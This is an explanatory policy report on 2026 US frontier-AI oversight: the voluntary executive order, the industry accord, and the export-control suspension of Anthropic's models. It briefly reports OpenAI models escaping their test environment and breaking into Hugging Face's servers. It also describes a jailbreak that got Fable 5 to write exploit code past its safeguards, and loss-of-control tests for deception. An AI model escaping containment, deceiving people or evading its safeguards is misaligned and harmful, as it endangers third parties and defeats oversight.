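# Should US AI legislation follow the executive-order approach, and what would mandatory pre-release disclosure add?

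## What would Congress be choosing between?

No US federal statute requires AI developers to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, or to disclose the results of any tests. Several states have passed laws of that kind. The main federal measure is Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June 2026. It lets developers voluntarily give the government access to examine their most capable models before release. Members of Congress have since proposed bills that would replace this voluntary arrangement with legal requirements.

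Congress would decide whether legislation should follow the executive order's approach, in which developers cooperate by choice and the executive branch works out the terms. It would also need to consider what a legal duty to disclose safety testing before release would add, since some developers already publish test results and already fall under state disclosure laws. On the first question, the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, suggested in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) that lawmakers consider whether to keep relying on voluntary engagement or to set federal requirements for testing certain models before release.

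### Orders, statutes and rules

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents have done so since George Washington asked department heads for an account of their affairs. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders* that an order has legal force only if it draws on a power in the Constitution or one that Congress has delegated. A president can therefore always use an order to direct officials, but can bind a private company only where one of those two sources allows it. Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns every task to a federal official and mentions developers only as parties who "would be able to" take part.

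A president can issue an order without a vote in Congress or a round of public comment. By custom, the White House budget office and the Justice Department review a draft first, though Richards notes that there is no legal penalty for skipping those steps. The same president or a later one can revoke an order just as quickly by issuing another. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power Congress delegated, and a court can stop officials from carrying out an unlawful order.

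A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. It can bind companies, individuals and agencies, within the limits of the Constitution. It stays in force until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or it reaches an expiry date set in its text.

Congress often leaves the technical details of a law to an agency. To make a rule, the agency normally publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version, which binds those the statute allows it to regulate. The Administrative Procedure Act sets out these steps, and people can sue an agency that ignores them. The Supreme Court has held that courts cannot review the president's own actions directly under that act. To withdraw a rule, an agency must usually repeat the procedure. Congress can also override a rule by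 statute, and a court can set aside one that exceeds the agency's powers. An agency needs authority from a statute to make a binding rule, so if a president orders one to regulate AI developers, it can do so only as far as existing law allows.

### Frontier models and their tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and several laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) arithmetic operations used in training. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the use of such thresholds in American bills to an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Other bills use dollar thresholds. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system only if its training cost more than $100 million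 in computing and, where a company offers it to others, that company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Order 14409 instead defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold set by the director of the National Security Agency. A cheaply trained model that hacks well could fall under the order but not the state laws, and the reverse could be true of a very large model that hacks poorly.

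Before release, developers look for three dangers in particular: that a model will help people carry out cyberattacks, that it will help them make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and that its makers will lose control of it. CSIS found that every state bill it compared also covers weapons and cyberattacks, and that most cover loss of control. The bills count harm as catastrophic only if it exceeds 50 or 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

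To test models' hacking ability, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic released to a restricted group in April 2026, was the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With so few attempts, chance may explain part of the difference. But the later version also went to Anthropic's partners, so anyone who had read only the earlier result might have underestimated the model those partners were using. A duty to disclose "before release" therefore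 has to specify which version the developer must describe.

Tests for loss of control look at how a model behaves. Anthropic itself designed and ran an automated assessment of two models it released in June 2026, searching for behaviour such as deceiving people or going along with a user's harmful request. It reported a low level of such behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, in its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

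Developers usually publish such findings in a transparency report on a single model, which many of them call a system card. A safety framework is a broader document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks across all its models. Test results can also shape how a model is released. In a later system card, Anthropic describes releasing one model in two versions, a general one that refuses certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity and a less restricted one for vetted users.

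### Four levels of obligation

Proposals for governing these models fall on a scale, according to how much they take out of the developer's hands.

| Level | What the developer owes | Who decides on release | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cooperation | Nothing in law; it may share models or results | The developer | Executive Order 14409 |
| Compulsory disclosure | Publish its safety practices and test results, or report them to the government | The developer | California's SB 53 |
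| Compulsory testing | Let a government agency or an outside auditor examine its models or practices | The developer, unless the law adds a power to block | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Licensing | Get the government's approval before release | The government | The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill |

Voluntary cooperation can involve real testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for publishing results and did not include every frontier company.

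Under mandatory disclosure, a developer can be punished for saying nothing or making a false statement, but it still chooses the tests and judges the results. Mandatory testing adds an outside check, which state legislators have hesitated to require. According to CSIS, earlier drafts of both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that provision. The final laws require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation.

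Under licensing, a company can't release a model until an official approves it, while under a power to block, it can release the model unless an official stops it. A slow or short-staffed agency would therefore hold models back under licensing but let them through under a power to block. Some bills combine levels. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and also let the commerce secretary block a release, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

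### Instrument and strength

The choice between an executive order and a statute is separate from the choice between voluntary and binding duties, since either instrument can contain either kind. The debate often treats orders as a light touch and statutes as a heavy one because Order 14409 is voluntary and most of the bills would be binding.

Congress could establish CAISI by statute and fund its testers, while keeping participation voluntary and placing no new obligations on developers. A later president could not then abolish the office without Congress.

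Executive action can also compel developers. Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the government issued an export-control directive that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service says this required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, predicted that even the voluntary scheme might prove close to mandatory, because a developer that declined to take part would risk national-security scrutiny and damage to its reputation. Hashim and colleagues argue that the licensing system in the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

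Arguments about one choice therefore don't settle the other. A later president can revoke an executive order, which is a reason to prefer a statute, whether or not the statute imposes any duties. Because a disclosure duty might go out of date, Congress has a reason to let an agency revise its details by rulemaking, but disclosure itself can still be mandatory.

### Timeline

- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety.
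- **January 20, 2025:** Trump rescinds it.
- **September and December 2025:** The governors of California and New York sign SB 53 and the RAISE Act.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409.
- **June 12, 2026:** The government issues its export-control directive on Anthropic's models.
- **August 4, 2026:** Leading AI companies agree to a voluntary review framework, which the White House keeps unpublished, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).
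- **September 29, 2026:** Six companies sign a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
- **November 3, 2026:** Democrats win both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.
- **December 3, 2026:** The accord's signatories agree to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

### The main camps

The White House wants companies to police themselves. Trump told reporters that the September accord was morally binding, and its text says Congress or regulators might one day turn its measures into law, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Industry has been divided even on voluntary review. In May, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, led a late push against the planned executive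 order, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

Supporters of a light statute want one set of national rules on transparency, audits and incident reports to replace differing state rules. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered such a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trahan has since rewritten the bill to keep stricter state laws in force, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

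A third camp wants binding federal control, with the power to block a release. It includes Senator Adam Schiff, the Democrat behind the MONITOR Act, and the three House members, one of them a Republican, who wrote the SAFE AI Act. Others want to stop development altogether. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence), and a new campaign group, Irreplaceable, wants to halt all frontier development, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

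Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the Congress that begins in January 2027, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Until Trump's term ends in January 2029, a binding statute will therefore need either his signature or the votes of many Republicans.

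## What does the June 2026 executive order ask of developers?

Until Congress passes a statute, two voluntary measures govern the relationship between the White House and frontier model developers. Executive Order 14409 deals with access to models before release, and covers only those that are unusually good at hacking. Six companies also signed an accord in September on how each checks itself, which covers more kinds of danger.

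### Section 3, step by step

Most of the order deals with national cyber defence. Section 2 tells agencies to protect their own systems and to form a clearinghouse in which the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and coordinate repairs. Section 3 deals with frontier models. The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days to produce a method of measuring how well models hack and a framework through which developers could share the ones that hack best. The secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security lead this work jointly. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) acts for the secretary of War, and the head of CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, acts for the secretary of Homeland Security. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and its testers.

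Officials measure models with a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of standard tests for comparing them. Before setting the threshold for a "covered frontier model", the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. The law firm Freshfields notes that the order never defines the term, which gives the agencies wide discretion over how many models it covers. Another firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it normally could on a federal standard. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers, but only "as appropriate".

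The framework then gives developers three options. They can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered model. If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", outside organisations that receive the model early and use it to strengthen their defences. A model that finds software flaws helps a hospital or a water company most if they can patch those flaws before attackers have the same tool.

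The order's window for government access is up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts usually describe it as 30 days before public release. It also does not set how long partners have access before the public does. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could give officials a model for only a weekend and still meet the terms. The order does not specify what officials should examine or what should happen if they conclude that the model is dangerous. It promises to protect developers' confidential information and intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray points out that the details remained to be negotiated.

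Section 3 ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority other laws give agencies. The government therefore kept its export-control powers, which it used ten days later to restrict Anthropic's models.

### What the order leaves out

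Developers can ignore the framework without breaking a rule or facing a penalty under the order. If a developer does take part, neither it nor the administration has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The threshold measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that tends to deceive its users, falls outside the scheme unless it is also good at hacking. CBS News reported in September that Anthropic had stopped several efforts by scientists to use its model Claude for research that might have led to biological weapons, a danger the order would not have prompted officials to look for.

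The access window also depends on a planned release. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer may ask for a ruling on a model during internal testing, but the order does not give the government access until the developer is preparing to share the model with partners. The government may therefore never get access to a model that a company uses only for its own work.

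Under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government or any other person. A developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 60 days, and a hospital could not use it to challenge its exclusion from the trusted partners. Either might have a claim under another law.

### The draft Trump rejected in May

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on May 21 but dropped it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. That draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model before trusted partners received it. Some in industry had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order set the limit at 30 days, according to a client note from the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

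Developers had reason to care about the length of the wait. AI companies were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the nonprofit's lawsuit seeking publication of the framework. At that pace, a model that waited 90 days might have a successor before its partners saw it. Trump said he had abandoned the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

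Besides shortening the window, the signed order changed little, though it added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the technology industry. He also said that Sacks had "lost the war" because Trump signed practically the same document, and that companies still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory.

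### An unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, and people in the industry expected it to mirror the evaluations already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported. The next day, officials discussed it privately with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

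Accounts differ on how much those companies had seen beforehand. Data Privacy + Security Insider reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which returned joint edits. Semafor's sources said shortly before the meeting that the companies had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be true if the final text differed from the draft.

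The fullest description of the meeting is an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). It reported that the framework covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. Government advisers told the companies that they would not, for now, seek voluntary tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The exemption matters because a developer that discovers a danger after release can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one. The article also reported that the White House had put no single office in charge, and that the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together.

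Protect Democracy asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its complaint seeks the procedures, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for choosing partners, but not the classified tests or the threshold. It also cites a report by the news site Axios in which a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said the administration would not "broadcast" it to everyone just because it was unclassified.

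The government released 132 pages in September, which the AI critic Marcus considered only a "very partly" revealed framework in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). On October 30 the government refused to release the rest, despite an agreement it had made with Protect Democracy the month before, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The 30 withheld records total 60 pages and include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, as Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reported from the government's index.

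The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national-security information, although the official said in August that it was unclassified. The government may have classified it since then, or the official may have been wrong. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question.

The index lists 28 messages, nearly all emails, sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17. Each named partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model, and the names came from confidential customer lists the government had received. This suggests that developers propose partners from among their customers and officials approve them. The earliest messages were sent more than a month before the framework was finished, so the government was vetting partners before it had settled the rules for doing so.

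A company that was not at the August meeting has to decide, without having read the terms, whether to take part. Congress has had little more information. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it was using and to call for transparent rules in a statute.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page agreement. The White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft attended the August meeting but did not sign.

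Each company that trains and deploys frontier models undertakes to do four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes in full:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
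2. Give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses whether the controls work.
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors oversee the arrangement and receive reports from everyone involved.

The accord is broader than Order 14409 in some respects. It covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and because it applies during training, it covers models that a company has not released. But it gives the government no access to any model and requires no test before a release. The auditor checks only whether the company's controls work as the company intends, not whether they are good enough. The findings go to the board, and nothing obliges the company to publish them or delay a model because of them. Duball, in *White House, major AI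 developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the White House had announced no means of enforcement.

The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and agreed on some dates. The White House published them that evening.

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
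| December 31, 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls on how models behave |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The wording of the statement, which CNA quotes, makes some of these pledges firmer than others. The signatories "committed" to the minimum standards, but will only "aim" to hold the board meeting. They have to announce by the end of December how they will introduce the controls, but there is no deadline for introducing them. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work either. A company could therefore meet every deadline by the end of January without an auditor having examined anything.

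Each company will also write its own minimum standards. The accord provides for the companies to meet and agree on common practices, but they do not have to adopt a shared standard by the December dates. Two companies could therefore both comply even if one sets much stricter limits for its models than the other.

### The case for voluntary cooperation

In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the fact sheet that accompanied the order, the White House argues that private companies lead the world in AI, so the government should work with them and not stifle them with unnecessary rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president made the same argument when the accord came out.

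Part of this is about expertise. Trump told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. Reed Albergotti's Semafor column, *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, argues that the private sector knows far more about AI safety than the government does, and that nobody can yet certify a model as safe. Aviation was in a similar state in the 1920s and became safe only after decades of regulation and research. On this view, early access lets officials prepare for new models without having to enforce a standard that no one knows how to write. That is a good reason not to license models yet, but a weaker reason to oppose mandatory disclosure, since a developer can report the tests it ran even if no one has agreed on what counts as passing.

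Supporters can also point to what companies have done voluntarily. Google, Microsoft and xAI made their testing agreements with CAISI before Trump signed the order, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review under the new framework, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "productive". After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. All of that was public within about six weeks, as Protect Democracy notes in its complaint. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the September accord as a path towards a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves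 questions open.

But a company's goodwill after an accident does not show that it takes enough care beforehand. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in, and that its executives had called for faster testing. The industry is also less united against binding rules than the goodwill argument implies. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Yicai, so the government could pass such a law without necessarily losing the company's cooperation.

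The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. It had a framework 60 days after the order, and the companies added dates to the accord about nine weeks after signing it. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force on AI. The executive branch's speed has still depended partly on Congress. The order's clearinghouse, which the White House announced on July 14 as GOLD EAGLE, relies on a 2015 law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. Those protections lapsed for about six weeks in fall 2025, and Congress then renewed them only for short periods. A senior official acknowledged at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without another renewal.

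Secrecy is most clearly justified when a test result would help an attacker. A published account of which systems a model can break into, and how, would help anyone with access to a similar model. Albergotti argues that the government may also want to keep its own offensive and defensive plans private. These reasons justify classifying the tests, the threshold and some results. They do much less to justify hiding the rules for taking part or the criteria for choosing partners, which Protect Democracy has requested. Albergotti concedes that secret methods of approving medicines or testing cars would not inspire confidence either. A statute could protect dangerous details just as well by requiring developers to report them to the government in confidence and publish the rest.

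The last argument for a voluntary scheme is competition with China. The White House believes the United States must stay ahead in AI, CBS News reports, and any delay to an American model gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Under a voluntary scheme, a company can decline a review that would shrink its lead too much, or negotiate a shorter one. How much this matters depends on how many companies would do so. If they all accept the full 30 days, as the government hopes, they lose as much time to their rivals as they would under a law requiring 30 days.

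## How did a voluntary scheme come to hold back releases?

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the voluntary framework, the government held back new models by issuing a legal order to Anthropic and making an informal request to OpenAI. Critics on the left and the right concluded that American developers now need permission to release their strongest models, even though the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

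### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, the version for the general public, has filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

The government had already helped Anthropic test Fable 5. In the weeks before release, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks. Anthropic said at launch that no safeguard would be perfect.

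Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of them. They prompted Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The researchers' report reached the government. One official told Axios that officials had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that a senior White House official defended the controls to Politico as a last resort, saying officials had first spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate. Neither of Anthropic's two public accounts mentions such a request.

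Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter said that, until further notice, the company had to apply for an individual licence before transferring either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. In export law, "foreign person" covers foreign companies and people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, so the term included some of Anthropic's staff. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the requirement and notes that Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

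The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Transformer argues that the government wanted this result and used a ban on foreigners to get it. An official's remark to Axios supports that reading. The official said the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its national-security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, a goal that has little to do with users' nationality.

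The government gave Anthropic almost no process. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It objected that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. On June 18 four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask when officials had first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, what it would have to do to get the models back and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether the department had measured other developers' models against the same standard.

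### How the models came back

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 he let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, including their foreign employees, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it went offline.

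By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded further promises by Anthropic to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and provide Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. Anthropic also published its own commitments, which include giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work beside them and computing power for their research.

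Lutnick then wrote on X that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports. Because the two sides had settled the terms in private, other developers could not tell what they had to do to get the same approval.

Anthropic's tests cast doubt on whether the jailbreak was dangerous enough to justify the order. The company asked eight other models to write the exploit, and all of them succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If Anthropic's account is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took nothing away from attackers. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.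 The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it.

Officials had a reason to worry on June 12. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, a broader jailbreak would have given any user the hacking ability that Anthropic reserved for vetted defenders. A report of a narrow bypass might have been the first sign of a wider one. Checking for that would justify a short pause more easily than a 19-day pause without a published explanation.

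### The request to OpenAI

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners instead of the public. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the company had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and it limited the launch at the government's request. OpenAI cited no legal order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch.

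About 20 organisations got access. The White House had approved them, the list was not public and others had no way to apply, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. OpenAI said only that it had told officials about the partners' participation.

OpenAI's announcement does not explain what worried the government. In the company's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, was OpenAI's best yet at hacking but fell short of the level the company calls critical. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI added that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for the phased release. OpenAI may therefore have had its own reason for caution, though not enough to have planned a restricted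 launch without the request.

OpenAI said it went along because this was the surest route to a wide release within weeks. It added that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. On July 8, twelve days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad release.

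OpenAI's delay was shorter than Anthropic's. It also did less damage, because no customer yet relied on GPT-5.6, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The request to OpenAI also changed how observers understood the action against Anthropic. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military use of its models, and the company was fighting the designation in court. Many people therefore suspected that the export order was part of the same dispute. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from the hold on GPT-5.6 that the government was setting a policy for the whole industry rather than singling Anthropic out. The newsletter Longer Ramblings' *Fables* agrees that the government was applying a general principle, but notes that OpenAI entered a voluntary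 process while Anthropic received an order with no timeline or clear justification. Hostility to Anthropic could still explain why officials treated it so much more harshly.

### The case that this is licensing

One of the earliest arguments that the scheme is in practice involuntary came from the political right. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on the day of the GPT-5.6 launch, the essayist recalled predicting that the "voluntary" order would create an involuntary system of approval before release. The essay's main complaint is that nobody knows what a company must do to get approved. In the essayist's view, even the administration did not know what safety measures would make it comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

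The fullest argument that the scheme amounts to licensing comes from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner, who runs its technology policy work, argues that the president now controls what a licensing authority controls: the standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public gets it. Conner accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that the steps work together because the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to every other developer. Two weeks after that action, OpenAI agreed to a request that it disliked.

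Conner's deeper worry is abuse. With no public rules, a president could secretly approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one, hold back one company's model while allowing the release of one from a rival in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to what a model tells its users. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that because the framework remains unpublished, outsiders cannot tell which models it covers, who has read it or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

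Neither episode is licensing in the strict sense of compulsory approval before release. The Commerce Department explicitly imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic, but only for two named models already on the market, which works more like a power to block. OpenAI waited for approval before its wide release, but no rule required it to. Any other developer could legally have released a new model that month without asking anyone.

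A company deciding what to do would care more about the consequences of refusing than about the definition. According to officials, Anthropic turned down a request to pause and lost its two best models within hours. OpenAI agreed to a request and had its wide launch approved in twelve days. Even with only two cases to go on, a cautious developer of a model that hacks well would ask officials before releasing it. The framework has made part of this routine, since officials now appear to clear the partners that developers propose.

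However, the details of the framework that have come out do not include a veto over public release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes how officials are to store the models they receive in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who uses them. The threat to releases comes from export-control powers outside the framework, which the government has already shown it will use.

The arrangement is in one respect harder on developers than a formal licence, because licence applicants can normally read the criteria and challenge a refusal. Transformer accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but it calls the June action the worst version of licensing because the action was arbitrary and came after release.

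### The reply: an emergency, not a licence

Defenders of the administration can point out that the executive order created no licence, and that the power Lutnick used against Anthropic comes from export-control law that predates the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority plausible, though the facts remained unclear. Others doubt that providing online access to a model counts as an export, and Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on June 23. Either way, revoking the executive order would not have protected Anthropic, because the Commerce Department did not act under it.

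The government also had grounds to treat the spring of 2026 as unusual. Mythos-class models had just proved able to carry out attacks that earlier models could not, and officials wanted time to strengthen their own defences. They described the export order as a last resort and ended both restrictions on general release within three weeks. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. CEPA, a think tank that criticised the action, acknowledges that "voluntary" frameworks may in practice need coercive tools. Without them, the government could do nothing about a dangerous model whose developer refused to cooperate.

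An emergency can excuse sending a letter without warning, but it is a weaker excuse for never publishing the evidence. It also does not easily excuse holding back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not yet released and officials had seen in advance. Some restrictions also outlasted the emergency, since Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

The Anthropic episode also gives developers less reason to take part in voluntary review. CEPA points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the US government then had it shut down within a day of another company's complaint. A developer that submits its model for testing might reasonably expect some assurance that it can sell the model, but the current arrangement provides none.

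### Rules with court review, or no review at all

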